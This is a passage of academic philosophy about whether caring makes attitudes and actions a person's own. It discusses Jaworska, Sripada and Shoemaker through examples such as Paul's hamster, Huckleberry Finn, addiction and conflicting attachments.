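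Jaworska keeps this explanation of authority but drops the requirement that the attitude be about one's own desires. A self-governing policy requires reflection, because a person must think about her desires and decide how to treat them. But when Jaworska says that caring supports "stable intentions, plans, and policies", she means policies about the object of the care. A boy whose rule is to ring his grandmother every Sunday has a policy about his grandmother, and he needn't have any view about his desire to ring her. His rule still ties one Sunday to the next, much as Ahmed's policy ties one year to another.

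A drawback of this change is that cares don't specify how to weigh conflicting desires. Ahmed's policy does, so he can use it to decide what to do when he wants revenge but also wants to keep the peace. If the boy also cares about his football team, and the team plays on Sundays, neither care settles what he should do. Jaworska's use of continuity is better suited to showing that both cares belong to his standpoint than to showing which should take priority.

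To have a single, lasting point of view is partly to have emotions, desires and plans that connect with each other, at a time and over time. A person's cares supply many of these connections, so they partly make up her point of view. She can't be a bystander to them, because to watch them from outside she would need a point of view that didn't already include them.

But many other things also make a person's mind continuous. Rosa has known her multiplication tables since she was seven, and she can still hum the theme from a television programme she disliked as a child. These connect her to her past, but they aren't part of her standpoint. Jaworska can answer that the relevant kind of standpoint is practical. It concerns what someone is *for* and what she is prepared to do about it. Rosa's concern for her brother gives her goals, while knowing her multiplication tables helps her pursue whatever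 goals she has. Shoemaker makes a similar point when he calls caring "the great motivator".

Calling cares "invariably internal" is also in some tension with calling them "more strongly" our own. An attitude is usually said to be either internal or not, but unity and continuity come in degrees. Rosa may care a little about whether the bakery on the corner stays open. That care organizes hardly anything, so if ownership depends on how much an attitude organizes, the care is hardly hers. It seems best to say that unity and continuity make some cares more central to a person's standpoint than others, and that even minor cares belong to it to some extent.

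### Paul's hamster and Paul's sweets

Hirsch illustrates Jaworska's account with an invented example. Paul is three, and a few weeks ago his parents gave him a hamster called Fluffy. Fluffy is nocturnal but sometimes comes out during the day. When he does, Paul is overjoyed, calls his parents over and spends hours at the cage. When Fluffy stays in his little house, Paul is sad and asks his mother whether he might be ill. Before the family goes on holiday, Paul makes his grandmother swear to check every day that Fluffy is still in the cage. Some mornings, Paul also asks for sweets, but if he doesn't get any, he forgets about them within an hour.

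Hirsch points out that Paul has had various feelings about Fluffy for some time, and they lead him to make plans. His wish for sweets arises by itself, leads only to a request and disappears. On Jaworska's account, Paul's concern for Fluffy is therefore a care, while his wish for sweets is a passing desire.

A desire can last a long time or be very strong without being a care. If Paul wanted sweets every morning for a year, his desire would have lasted longer than his concern for Fluffy, but it could still be the same simple desire recurring each day. If he screamed for twenty minutes when his mother said no, his desire would be very strong, but that wouldn't make it a care. Hirsch suggests that a grandmother who refuses to swear violates something more important to Paul than a grandmother who refuses him sweets. That may be right, though someone who judged by how loudly Paul protested might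 conclude the opposite.

Planning isn't enough either. Paul might learn to wait until his parents were in the garden, then drag a chair to the cupboard where they keep the sweets. This would take some ingenuity, and it would link his actions over time. But he would be planning only to eat sweets, and once he had eaten enough, he would have no further interest in the rest.

His concern for Fluffy has a different structure, because his feelings depend on how he thinks Fluffy is doing. His request to his grandmother shows this best. Paul will be away and won't get to enjoy the hamster whatever she does, but he still wants someone to look in the cage. He also thinks Fluffy may be ill because he hasn't come out, and is sad about it. These responses support each other. We would expect Paul to be pleased if his grandmother rang to say that Fluffy was running on his wheel, and miserable on the beach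 if she said that the cage was empty.

Even so, Paul might care only about having a hamster and not about how the hamster is. He asks her to check that Fluffy is *still there*, and a child might ask the same about a favourite toy he is afraid of losing. His question about illness counts against this reading. A better test would be whether he would mind if Fluffy were safely in the cage but in pain.

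Paul can't reflect on any of this, and as Hirsch says, he can't even judge whether it is sensible to worry that Fluffy might simply vanish. If identification required him to examine his worry and approve of it, he couldn't identify with it. Hirsch follows Jaworska in thinking that he can identify with his care through his emotions instead. She admits that the account doesn't say exactly when a pattern becomes a care, and asks whether Paul would need a day or at least a week. She replies that nearly every theory on which autonomy comes in degrees has trouble setting thresholds. This is fair, and the account doesn't need a precise number of days. After one afternoon with Fluffy, Paul might well have only an enthusiasm. After a few weeks of noticing, worrying and making arrangements, it is more natural to say that he cares.

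### Grudges and obsessions

If an attitude is a person's own because it unifies her psychology, then some unattractive attitudes seem to qualify. Suppose Leonard's business partner cheated him fifteen years ago. Leonard still reads the man's company accounts, goes to bed happy when the figures are bad, and once moved a family holiday to watch the man testify in court. The grudge connects Leonard's memories, moods and plans more thoroughly than most people's hobbies connect theirs. A critic can say that the grudge has taken over Leonard's life, and that an argument that counts it as his own is mistaken.

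The best reply is to accept that the grudge is his own. We can say that an attitude belongs to someone's standpoint without praising it, and an account of where Leonard stands would be badly misleading if it left out his former partner. The grudge probably also depends on more familiar cares. He doesn't care about the partner in the sense of wanting him to do well, but he may care a great deal about his own good name or the firm they built together. His misery and delight make sense in light of these cares.

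Leonard might wish he could let the matter drop. On Frankfurt's original account, that wish could place the grudge outside him. Jaworska thinks all cares are internal, so she has to say that a man who hates one of his own cares is in conflict with himself. Jech raises a related difficulty, arguing that Frankfurt's attempt to make caring the foundation of practical reason undermines his account of identification and dissociation. If caring gives people their standpoint, it is harder to explain how disapproving of a care could remove it from that standpoint. This may be the right result for a grudge, since someone who has nursed a grievance for fifteen years can't make it foreign to him just by declaring that he is sick of it. The claim is harder to defend for addictions and for cares that somebody else has implanted.

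Obsessions are harder for Jaworska to deal with than grudges. Suppose Clare is terrified that she has left the gas on. She checks the cooker eight or nine times before work, chose a job within walking distance so that she can check at lunch, and hasn't spent a night away from home since her twenties. Her fear has organized her days, career and holidays for decades, and she plans around it with great skill. Yet she experiences it as an affliction, and many people would say that, like a migraine, it is not part of her standpoint.

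Ordinary cares often disrupt people's lives. Joan's concern for Sam kept her from a job interview, and parents of sick children sometimes lose careers and marriages. So although Clare's fear makes her late and kept her from her sister's wedding, it isn't enough to object that the fear disrupts her life and doesn't unify it. If disruption disqualified an attitude, it would also rule out much of what people care about most deeply.

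A better reply is that Clare's fear doesn't respond to how her home is doing. If it were simply part of her caring about her home, it would go away once she had seen that the gas was off. It fades for a minute and then returns, although she has learned nothing new about the cooker. So by the account of caring in the previous section, the fear is not itself a care. She does care about the house and the people in it, and that care is her own. The obsession draws on it, which may be why the fear feels both urgent and foreign to her.

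This reply works, but it changes the argument. If Clare's fear is excluded because it doesn't respond to how its supposed object is doing, then unity alone doesn't make an attitude internal. A care is internal because it connects a person's emotions, desires and plans *by* responding to how something she treats as important is doing. Jaworska's description of caring already includes both parts, but anyone who uses her argument should state both, because something that isn't a care, such as a bad back, can also organize a person's life for decades.

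### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Another objection is to the first step of the numbered argument, that some children and people with Alzheimer's disease care about things. Frankfurt thinks that caring requires higher-order desires and that small children lack them, so he will say that Paul is only attached to Fluffy. To Frankfurt, Jaworska seems to assume her conclusion that caring needs no reflection.

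A sharper version of the objection is that "care" may have a thin sense, in which Paul obviously cares, and a thick sense, which includes commitment to one's desires, in which cares are obviously internal. If the argument uses the thin sense to claim that children care and the thick sense to claim that caring is always internal, both claims are true, but together they don't show that children's cares are internal.

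Jaworska can reply to the charge of circularity that she has evidence for the first step which doesn't depend on her theory. According to Hirsch, she relies on studies in developmental psychology for children. For people with Alzheimer's disease, she says that nobody has documented the matter systematically but that individual cases provide a good deal of evidence. We can also describe Paul without using the word "care", by listing what makes him happy, what worries him and what he asks his grandmother to do. We say that Rosa cares about her brother, although she, like Paul, has never reflected on her concern. If we say this because of the same sort of pattern, then Frankfurt needs a reason to deny that Paul cares, beyond the fact that his theory requires it.

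The remaining charge is that "care" changes its meaning halfway through the numbered argument. The evidence about children does not answer this charge, because it can show only that they have the emotional pattern, which the critic may grant. Jaworska needs a reason to think that caring in the thin sense is internal, and the argument from unity and continuity is supposed to provide one. That argument applies to the emotional pattern itself and does not refer to commitment to one's desires. The numbered argument is therefore not circular, but it depends on the argument from unity much more than it appears to, so someone who rejects the argument from unity has little reason to accept that the cares of non-reflective people are internal.

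A critic who still insists that an attitude is internal only if the person endorses it has to explain what makes the endorsement the person's own. If it takes another endorsement, the regress returns. If it is enough that the endorsement helps to hold the person's life together over time, as Bratman's answer suggests, then the critic needs a reason why a care that also does this shouldn't have the same standing. A reflective policy may do it better, because it can settle conflicts that cares leave open. That would suggest that someone with such policies governs herself more fully than Paul does, but not that his concern for Fluffy merely occurs in him.

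## When does an action express a care?

A care can be entirely a person's own and still have nothing to do with most of what she does. Rosa cares about her brother as much when she scratches her elbow as when she cooks his soup without salt, but only the cooking expresses her care. In *Self-Expression* (2016), the philosopher Chandra Sripada tries to say exactly what the difference is. He holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if it expresses their deep self, the set of attitudes that make up their fundamental standpoint. So he needs to explain which attitudes belong to the deep self and how an action comes to express them.

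### Sripada's four dispositions

Sripada thinks the deep self consists of a person's cares. He introduces them through Katya, a student who wants to catch a bus only so that she can get to class, pass organic chemistry, take her medical degree and become a competent doctor. She wants all this in order to relieve the suffering of people in need, which she wants for its own sake. She therefore cares about relieving suffering but not about catching the bus.

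On Sripada's account, four dispositions together make up a care. One is to want something for its own sake, and another is to go on caring about it. He imagines offering someone a pill that would erase one of her attitudes. She can be indifferent to losing a mere desire that has no bearing on anything she cares about, but it would be very strange for her to be indifferent to losing a care. She might decide to take the pill, but part of her would resist, and she would tend to feel the change as a loss.

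A care also disposes a person to judge its object favourably. A man who cares about developing his talent for opera tends to think doing so is worthwhile, or that he has a reason to practise. The remaining disposition is to feel emotions that depend on how the object is faring. Someone who cares about children who have lost their homes in a war is anxious when a vote at the United Nations threatens them and glad when they get help.

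Shoemaker and Jaworska rely mainly on the emotions. Sripada adds something like Frankfurt's desire to go on wanting and something like Seidman's disposition to believe in reasons. Someone can still have all four of Sripada's dispositions without endorsing his own caring. The spurned parent who wishes he didn't care about his child disapproves of his caring on the whole, but Sripada requires only that some part of him would be sorry to lose it. Cases where someone has only some of the dispositions are harder. A toddler may have no attitude towards her own caring. And if depression has permanently flattened Joan's feelings, she might still want Sam's good for its own sake, want to go on wanting it, and judge it good. Sripada doesn't say whether those three dispositions are enough without the emotional one.

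He identifies the deep self with cares because he thinks that for a person to have these dispositions toward something is for it to matter to her. If she wants a thing for itself, is committed to it, thinks it good, and is happy or miserable depending on how it does, he thinks it couldn't be unimportant or alien to her. Jaworska's argument was about what holds a person's mind together, whereas his is about what it is for something to matter. His fits minor cares more easily, since the bakery on the corner can matter to Rosa a little without organizing much of her life.

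### Being wrong about one's own cares

Because a care consists of dispositions, someone can have a care without knowing it, or believe he has one when he doesn't. Sripada therefore distinguishes what belongs to a person's self from what the person takes to belong to it. He adapts an example of Watson's, in which a man with a puritanical upbringing judges that he should avoid sexual pleasure at all costs. In Sripada's version, the man thinks he cares about sexual propriety but is mistaken, because none of his attitudes towards propriety has the four dispositions. He may care about pleasing his family and his church, and that may explain his reactions. One way to find out might be to ask how he would feel if his family and church changed their minds. If he would be relieved and wouldn't miss the old rules, he probably didn't care about propriety.

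People usually care about what they think they care about. Where the two differ, Sripada thinks responsibility depends on the person's actual cares. He also uses the puritanical man against theories like Watson's. Those theories have to say which of a person's judgments make up her standpoint, and this man's judgment about sex doesn't seem to be part of his standpoint. Watson's appeal to a cool moment doesn't settle the matter, because the man might condemn sex even when he is calmest. Sripada suggests that he might need a fit of lust to learn where he really stands.

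### The father's aspirin

Sripada uses the case of Jimmy, whose son has gone missing in Afghanistan, to show that an action can result from a care without expressing it. Jimmy worries so continuously that he gets a severe headache, and he takes an aspirin for it. He would not have taken the aspirin if he hadn't cared about his son, so his caring is among the causes of what he did, but taking the aspirin doesn't express that caring.

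Something has to be added to causation. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, credit an earlier paper of Sripada's with the requirement that an action also be in harmony with the deep self. That excludes actions that conflict with what a person cares about, but it doesn't obviously exclude the aspirin, because swallowing a pill is perfectly compatible with loving one's son. The 2016 account replaces harmony with two more exact principles:

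- An action expresses a motive if and only if the motive pushes in favour of that action, strongly enough, within the psychological processes that produce it.
- An action expresses the self if and only if the motive it expresses is one of the person's cares.

Jimmy's love for his son causes his headache, but he takes the aspirin because he wants to be rid of the pain. His love does not incline him either way about taking it. If he took the tablet to think clearly enough to ring the embassy, his love would incline him to take it, and the same movement of his hand would express his care.

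The processes Sripada has in mind vary widely. In the simplest case, a man deliberates about whether to stay at work or watch his son play baseball, and his caring about his son gives extra weight to the game. But a care can also incline someone towards an action without their noticing. Sripada's example is Reza, who is ten. His mother tells him to turn off the television and go outside, where he meets Elian, a boy who has just moved in next door. They play together, and Reza feels a warm glow. The next day his mother asks whether he wants to watch television or go out. The thought of playing with Elian attracts him, though he can't say exactly why, and he goes out.

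According to Sripada, Reza cares about friendly contact with other people, even if he is too young to put it that way. While he was playing, his emotional system registered that this care was being satisfied. The next day it made the prospect of playing with Elian feel pleasant, and this tipped his choice. So going out expressed his care even though he didn't have it in mind. This seems possible, but if he didn't have the care in mind, it is harder to check whether he has it. Reza may simply like trucks. We would learn more by seeing whether he was just as keen to go out when the trucks were there but Elian wasn't.

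Sripada extends the account to habits and emotions. A woman who cares about other people's happiness smiles at a stranger by chance, enjoys seeing him beam back, and gradually comes to smile at everyone she passes. Her smiling expresses her care even if she would be surprised to see a video of herself doing it. A film director who cares only about his own success is jealous when his son wins a prestigious award. He didn't choose the jealousy, but it expresses his care, because his selfishness leads him to see the award as something his son has taken from him. By contrast, when a woman fears house spiders but thinks her fear is completely irrational, the fear doesn't express a care, because the sight of the spider sets it off directly and nothing she cares about supports it.

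Even acting on a whim may express a care. If Jill suddenly decides to go to an amusement park and can't say why, Sripada suspects that she cares about her friends' company, new experiences or the thrill of the rides. He is probably right about many whims, but "new experiences" and "joy" are such broad cares that almost anything a person does could be traced to one of them. We would learn little from an account on which nearly every action expresses the self.

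### When cares conflict

This worry becomes more serious when a person's cares conflict. Sripada thinks a deep self can contain conflicting cares, and that some of them can be petty or even evil. He argues that theories based on judgment have more trouble allowing this. It is irrational to judge that an action both is and isn't the best one available, but it isn't irrational to care about two things that you can't have together.

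Sripada also holds that an action needs the support of only one care to express the self. He describes a woman who is devoted to her husband but flirts with a colleague because she is vain enough to want attention from other men. If we added up all her cares, they would weigh against flirting. Sripada still says that the flirting expresses her self and that she is responsible for it, because the vanity is part of her. Similarly, a dieter who gives in to temptation may be acting from self-indulgence or a lack of concern for her future, which are also part of her. Sripada uses this to distinguish weakness of will from compulsion, in which no part of the self supports the action.

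But if one care is enough, Frankfurt's unwilling addict would seem to express his liking for pleasure when he takes the drug. Sripada replies that health and relationships matter far more to the addict than pleasure does. By that reasoning, though, the wife's flirting wouldn't express her self either, since her husband matters more to her than a colleague's compliments. A better reply would use Sripada's requirement that the motive push strongly enough. If the addict would take the drug even when it had stopped giving him pleasure, his liking for pleasure contributes little to his taking it, whereas the wife flirts mostly out of vanity.

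### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example of someone acting from a care against his own judgment comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting runaways ask about Jim, Huck sends them away with a lie.

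Akrasia is acting against one's better judgment. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because his judgment is wrong and his action is right. They think he deserves praise for the lie. A theory that ties praise to reflective reason or higher-order volitions can't easily explain this, since Huck lied against his reflective judgment. On their theory, praise and blame depend on how well the attitudes behind an action are integrated into the person's whole personality, meaning how deep those attitudes are and how little they conflict with other deep attitudes. Sripada's explanation is simpler. Huck cares about Jim, and because this care motivated the lie, the lie expresses who Huck is.

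A defender of judgment can reply that Huck did judge in Jim's favour but never put the judgment into words. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, doesn't discuss Huck, but she replies this way about a serial killer's mother who goes on loving her son while calling him worthless. Smith doubts that the love is cut off from all evaluation. A woman who had given the boy up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel it, so the mother's love seems to respond to facts about the life they shared, and Smith thinks the mother treats these facts as reasons. Smith believes that people often see a consideration as counting in favour of something without noticing that they do, even when they say it doesn't count. In the same way, Huck might see Jim's kindness as a reason to protect him while sincerely believing that he has no such reason.

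Smith admits that she can't prove this about every emotional commitment, and that nobody can prove the opposite. This disagreement may not matter for the question of endorsement. Even if Huck has an unspoken judgment, he hasn't examined it or approved of acting on it, and it conflicts with the conclusion he reached when he did reflect. So the case still counts against the view that an action expresses a person's standpoint only if he reflectively endorses its motive. The case doesn't show that caring is free of evaluation, but Sripada doesn't need it to, because he thinks that cares dispose people to judge in favour of those cares.

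Twain's Huck may not fit this description. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and others have drawn from it. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* treats Huck as morally incapable of turning Jim in, because his sense of who he is leaves him without the motivation to do it. On that reading, he would resemble Joan at the door of the ward. Philosophers could avoid the dispute by inventing a boy who fits Arpaly and Schroeder's description exactly, and most of the argument would still hold.

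Surveys give a different reason for caution. In one that Faraci and Shoemaker describe, researchers asked people about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Among liberals, 57% said that only his feelings expressed his true self, but only about 26% of conservatives agreed. When Mark was a secular humanist who approved of same-sex relationships but had negative feelings about them, 68% of conservatives and 38% of liberals said that only his feelings expressed his true self. Many people therefore think that a feeling can express someone's true self even when it conflicts with his stated beliefs, but they are readier to think so when they share the feeling.

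Faraci and Shoemaker found something similar with cases modelled on Huck. They described Tom, a proud racist who sees a black man fall in the street. When Tom spat on the man, people blamed him less if he had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 6.68 if he had learned to respect everyone equally). When he went against his moral beliefs and helped the man up, the racist upbringing raised their praise from 4.28 to 5.40. In a later study with 307 participants, people also thought the racist upbringing made the spitting, but not the helping, less expressive of Tom's true self. If approval affects these judgments, Huck's lie may strike readers as deeply expressive of him partly because they admire it. Sripada's principles don't depend on whether an action is good, so readers' admiration is not evidence that Huck meets them.

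### What if Huck had turned Jim in?

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines a Huck who overcomes his reluctance, follows his judgment and hands Jim over, but is otherwise the same. This Huck seems blameworthy. But he acts against what he cares about, so on Sripada's theory the action doesn't express his self and he isn't responsible for it. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for actions that don't express their deep selves.

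Sripada could say that this Huck must care about something that favoured betraying Jim, such as property rights. Rudy-Hiller replies that we can nearly always find some care that fits an action, even when Sripada wants to deny that the action expresses the self. He also thinks that a norm can move people without their caring about it. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realize that she has been following the rules without caring about them. Huck might follow the conventional morality of his time in the same way.

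This is a strong objection to making expression a requirement for responsibility, but it doesn't undermine Sripada's account of expression. The objection depends on the claim that betraying Jim would not express what Huck cares about, and Sripada's two principles explain why it wouldn't. We can blame the second Huck for what he did while agreeing that he acted against what he cares about.

### Shoemaker on cares and commitments

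Shoemaker originally explained identification by cares alone, but he had widened the account by *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (Shoemaker 2018) locates the deep self in both a person's cares, understood as emotional dispositions, and her commitments, which make up her evaluative stance. Character traits are typically clusters of cares and commitments that strengthen and moderate one another. An action that comes from either source can express the deep self, so Huck's lie could express it through his care for Jim, independently of his moral opinions.

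Joan's case shows the advantage of including commitments. If her feelings for Sam have gone for good and she looks after him because she is determined to, Shoemaker can still say that every trip to the clinic expresses her deep self. But he then has to say which evaluative judgments count. Rudy-Hiller notes that Shoemaker excludes judgments that result from false consciousness, and asks what makes the remaining ones a person's own. If they must connect with the person's cares, then only cares determine what expresses the deep self, but if any judgment will do, the account no longer relies on the idea of a deep self.

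Shoemaker might answer that a commitment belongs to the deep self when it steadily guides a person's life, much as Bratman's policies do. The puritanical man's judgment about sex would then probably belong to his deep self, since it has guided him for years. Perhaps that is the right result, because a man who has turned down lovers on principle since he was twenty has taken a stand of some kind, even if he would feel no loss on giving it up.

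In his review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) expects some readers to be wary of morally assessing people for cares that are cut off from their evaluative judgments, and others to find such judgments even where Shoemaker sees none. Sripada suspected that a care lay behind Jill's whim, but according to Talbert, Shoemaker thinks someone can act on a whim that shows disregard for another person yet reveals nothing about the agent's character.

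Shoemaker can say this because he thinks there are several kinds of responsibility. Expressing the deep self matters for what he calls attributability. Carlsson, in *Shame and Attributability*, describes this as the kind that makes it appropriate to evaluate how an action reflects on someone's character, for instance by calling her kind or cowardly. Answerability concerns the quality of a person's judgment, and requires that she can see reasons against what she did as well as for it. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and requires a capacity for empathy. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty because it expresses his character, but still not be accountable in Shoemaker's sense because he can't appreciate what he has done to his victim.

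Smith denies that attributability is a kind of responsibility. She points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what some people do, but we don't call a woman cowardly when fear of contamination keeps her indoors. Smith thinks this is because we don't regard the woman as answerable for her fear. Shoemaker's explanation is that compulsive behaviour often doesn't express a person's cares or commitments. Even if Smith is right about responsibility, an action could express a care without making the person responsible in any way.

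### From responsibility to autonomy

Sripada and Shoemaker offer theories of responsibility rather than autonomy, but part of what they say applies to both. If people can govern themselves by acting from their cares, the care has to favour what they do, as Jimmy's love favours ringing the embassy and doesn't favour the aspirin. People also seem able to govern themselves by acting from a care without thinking about it, since parents who leap up when a child screams are hardly less self-governing than parents who stop to consult their values.

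But Sripada's principles can't serve as a complete account of autonomy. The director's jealousy expresses his care for his own success, yet he doesn't govern himself by being jealous. The dieter expresses her self-indulgence when she eats the cake, which helps explain why she is responsible for eating it, but giving in to temptation is a standard example of failing to govern oneself. Support from one small part of the self may be enough to make someone responsible for an action without making the action autonomous.

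The person's history may also matter. Zhang (2023), in *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think*, doubts that thoroughly indoctrinated people are responsible for actions that express the resulting deep self, and argues that people must have had the opportunity to shape their own selves. If responsibility requires this, autonomy probably requires at least as much.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* does take the step from expression to autonomy. It argues that people are autonomous when their actions come from their substantive commitments, and that no procedure of rational reflection makes them so. To avoid counting the dieter's eating the cake as autonomous, a view like this needs an account of how an action must relate to the rest of what a person cares about, not only to the care that produced it. Reza's choice looks better than the dieter's in this respect. He had two options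 and took the one favoured by something he cared about, and as far as we know nothing else he cared about counted against it.

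## Can a care be alien to the person who has it?

Frankfurt began with a man who could truthfully say that one of his desires wasn't his own. If every care is internal, nobody can truthfully say this about a care. Sripada accepts that result. Yet people talk about some of their cares as if those cares were alien to them. They say they hate how much their father's opinion still matters to them, or that being in love is like having an illness.

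Someone who thinks all cares are internal can say that a care feels foreign when it conflicts with other things the person cares about or believes, and she is viewing it from the standpoint of those other cares and beliefs. On this view, the conflict is real, but both sides of it are hers. This answer is more convincing in some cases than in others.

### People who love the drug

Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defends Frankfurt's view that the willing addict, unlike the unwilling one, is responsible for taking the drug. Neither addict can control what he does, so the difference in responsibility has to lie in what their actions express.

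McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, grants that this might be right about two imaginary addicts. But he points out that many real people struggling to give up a drug also care about being high. They want it for its own sake, think well of it, feel loss at the prospect of giving it up, and have the emotions about it that a care would produce. He cites two people from a study by Kennett, Matthews and Snoek. One loves using and dislikes only what comes with it, saying, "If I could use successfully I would." The other counts two years on heroin among the best of their life.

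On Sripada's theory, people like this who relapse seem to be weak-willed and responsible for what they do, like the dieter who eats the cake. McConnell finds this hard to accept because many of them relapse repeatedly over several years despite several rounds of treatment and are obviously miserable.

He suggests some replies Sripada could make. One is that a care for a drug is partly inauthentic because the drug causes abnormal surges of dopamine, which make the person's desire for it and opinion of it disproportionate. But parents' love for their children is often disproportionate too, and nobody concludes that the love isn't theirs.

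McConnell also suggests that some people care about being high only some of the time. A man may see great value in it on Friday night and none on Saturday morning. McConnell calls this "care-shift". Watson similarly noticed that a desire can influence what a person judges worthwhile for exactly as long as he has the desire. A care is a lasting pattern, so if a man's good opinion of heroin comes and goes with his craving, it is probably part of the craving rather than a care. This may be true of some people who relapse, but it doesn't seem true of the person with the two good years, who says they will never regret taking heroin.

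He also suggests that responsibility comes in degrees, so people are less to blame when they act on a care that conflicts with most of their other cares. This is his most promising proposal, because it lets us believe these people when they say that both their love of the drug and their wish to be free of it are their own.

It also matters whether the care explains the relapse. Suppose a man who has been off heroin for a year misses it the way people miss a city they used to live in. He could miss it like that for decades without using it again. If he relapses in a week when the craving is so bad that he can't sleep, the craving is probably the main explanation. In that case he cares about being high, but his relapse doesn't express that care.

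There is also a practical reason not to call such a care alien. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Responsibility to Recover* that the disease model of addiction takes responsibility away from addicted people, that focusing on blame doesn't help them recover either, and that both approaches can rob them of agency. Telling a man that his love of heroin was never really his might have a similar effect, because it would deny his part in his own addiction.

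### Still loving someone who hurt her

Suppose Marta has left a husband who beat her. She changed her phone number, gave evidence against him, and doesn't intend to see him again. Then she hears that he has crashed his car, and she can't eat until she finds out whether he will live. She tells her sister, "That isn't me," and is disgusted with herself.

Suppose a woman's safety depended for years on knowing what mood a man was in, and any news of him still alarms her. Her alarm may be left over from those years rather than a sign of love. If so, she would relax on hearing that he was too badly hurt to come looking for her. But if she is glad when he recovers, and sorry months later to learn that he has lost his job, then she does care about him, and the question is whether that care is her own.

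Gorman (2018), in *The Minimal Approval View of Attributional-Responsibility*, argues that on every theory of the deep self, including those based on caring, an attitude is internal only if the person approves to some degree of being moved by it. On this view, whether Marta's care is alien to her would depend on whether she approves of being moved by it at all, and she says she doesn't.

But Gorman's view grew out of a remark by the philosopher Susan Wolf that suggests a different test. Wolf thought that a desire might not speak for someone if she would be just as happy to get rid of it as to satisfy it. Similarly, Watson says that a desire a person doesn't value can give her a reason to satisfy it, but only to stop it from bothering her, and a tranquilizer or a cold shower might work just as well.

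Marta's concern is different. Suppose that while the surgeons are operating, someone offers her a pill that would stop her minding whether her husband lives. She might have taken it gladly the week before. Now she wants him to live, and the pill would only relieve her own worry. This can be true of her although she disapproves of her love, and even if she never thinks about her motives.

She can have overwhelming reasons to stay away from someone she loves, so calling the love hers doesn't imply that she should go back to him. Calling it hers also helps explain why leaving was so hard. If her love had been like a migraine, she would have had no reason to miss him. When she says "That isn't me", she may still be right in another sense, because she won't let her love decide what she does.

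### Cares that other people put there

Marta's love began in an ordinary way, but some cares have suspicious origins. A radical group kidnapped and indoctrinated the heiress Patty Hearst, who then robbed a bank at her captors' direction. Sripada tentatively suggests that this manipulation prevented her deep self from influencing what she did. On this account, the attitudes her captors had drilled into her supported the robbery, but her deep self did not.

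However, Sripada can't exclude Hearst's attitudes merely because her captors produced them. On his view, whether an attitude is a care depends on the dispositions the person has now, not on how she got them. If Hearst had come to have all four dispositions towards the group's success, she would have cared about it, and the robbery would have expressed her self. But if her zeal would have vanished after a week at home, it may never have been a care. Her history is evidence of how deep the attitude went, but it doesn't settle whether the attitude was hers.

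In a more extreme case, suppose a neuroscientist secretly gives a man who has always found the sea dull a fully formed care for coral reefs. The next morning he weeps over a newspaper article about bleaching. Jaworska can say that the care isn't yet very much his own, because it has no connection with his past. But if he retrains as a marine biologist and works on reefs for ten years, the care will unify his life as well as most people's cares unify theirs. By then it seems right to say that the neuroscientist wronged him, but also that the care is his. After all, people often acquire lasting loves without choosing them, for instance from a father who took them to the cricket every Saturday.

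Oppression usually works slowly, and often through people who mean well. Helm's 1950s housewife takes pride in running her home well. Even if everyone around her had made sure that she would never consider any other life, it would be insulting to tell her that the pride wasn't really hers. We can object to how few options she had while accepting that she cares about her home. Her lack of options may matter a good deal more to the separate question of whether she governs herself when she acts on that care.

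### When two cares conflict

Amira wants to marry a man whom her parents will never accept, and she knows they will stop speaking to her if she does. On what Sripada calls a "homogenous" conception of the deep self, her attachments to him and to her parents cannot both be part of her self, so at least one must be alien to her. Sripada prefers a "mosaic" conception, on which both belong to her. Some people in her position have settled which attachment matters more, and others are torn. The mosaic conception seems right, because Amira will lose something she cares about whichever she chooses.

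Amira's case also shows how a care can feel foreign without being so. Her engagement seems like a kind of madness when she is at her parents' table, and her fear of upsetting them feels like something she ought to have outgrown when she is with her fiancé. Watson's point that people can reject some of their values only on the basis of others seems to hold for cares as well. Which care feels foreign to Amira depends on which one she is judging from, so the feeling can't show that either is alien to her.

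Often a person feels estranged from an action that still expresses something they care about. Sripada imagines Jeeves, a servant who genuinely esteems authority and nearly always defers to his disagreeable boss. When the boss insults him once too often, Jeeves angrily tells him to back off. Jeeves might well be astonished at himself, but Sripada thinks the outburst can still come from a small part of him that wants some respect, and that it is out of character only because that part rarely shows. If the outburst came from a blind rage with no basis in anything Jeeves cared about, Sripada would call it alien.

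The mosaic conception may not work for the most extreme conflicts. Watson is inclined to think that if someone is divided severely enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. If a person's cares fell into two groups that never affected each other, each care could still have all the dispositions Sripada describes, but the cares might not belong to any single point of view. Jaworska could explain this better than Sripada, since she ties ownership to psychological unity. Amira isn't divided in this way. She lies awake because she has both attachments in mind at once.

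### Is the puritanical man simply mistaken?

It can look as though no example could count against Sripada's view. If an attitude is a care, he says it belongs to the person, however she feels about it, and if it plainly doesn't belong to her, he can say it was never a care.

Sripada's treatment of the man with a puritanical upbringing encourages this suspicion. He says that he draws the example "very loosely" from Watson, but he reverses it. Watson's man judges that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing, and the inhibitions from his puritan upbringing don't reflect where he stands. In Sripada's version, the man judges that he should avoid sexual pleasure, and that judgment doesn't reflect where he stands. Sripada says the man is "simply wrong" to think that he cares about sexual propriety.

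Sripada invented this man, so he can stipulate that. But another man with the same upbringing might refuse a pill that would make him relaxed about sex, feel proud of resisting temptation, and keep his standards after his church loosened its own. If this second man also wanted propriety for its own sake, Sripada would have to agree that the man cared about it, and that this care was part of his deep self, even though it came from his upbringing.

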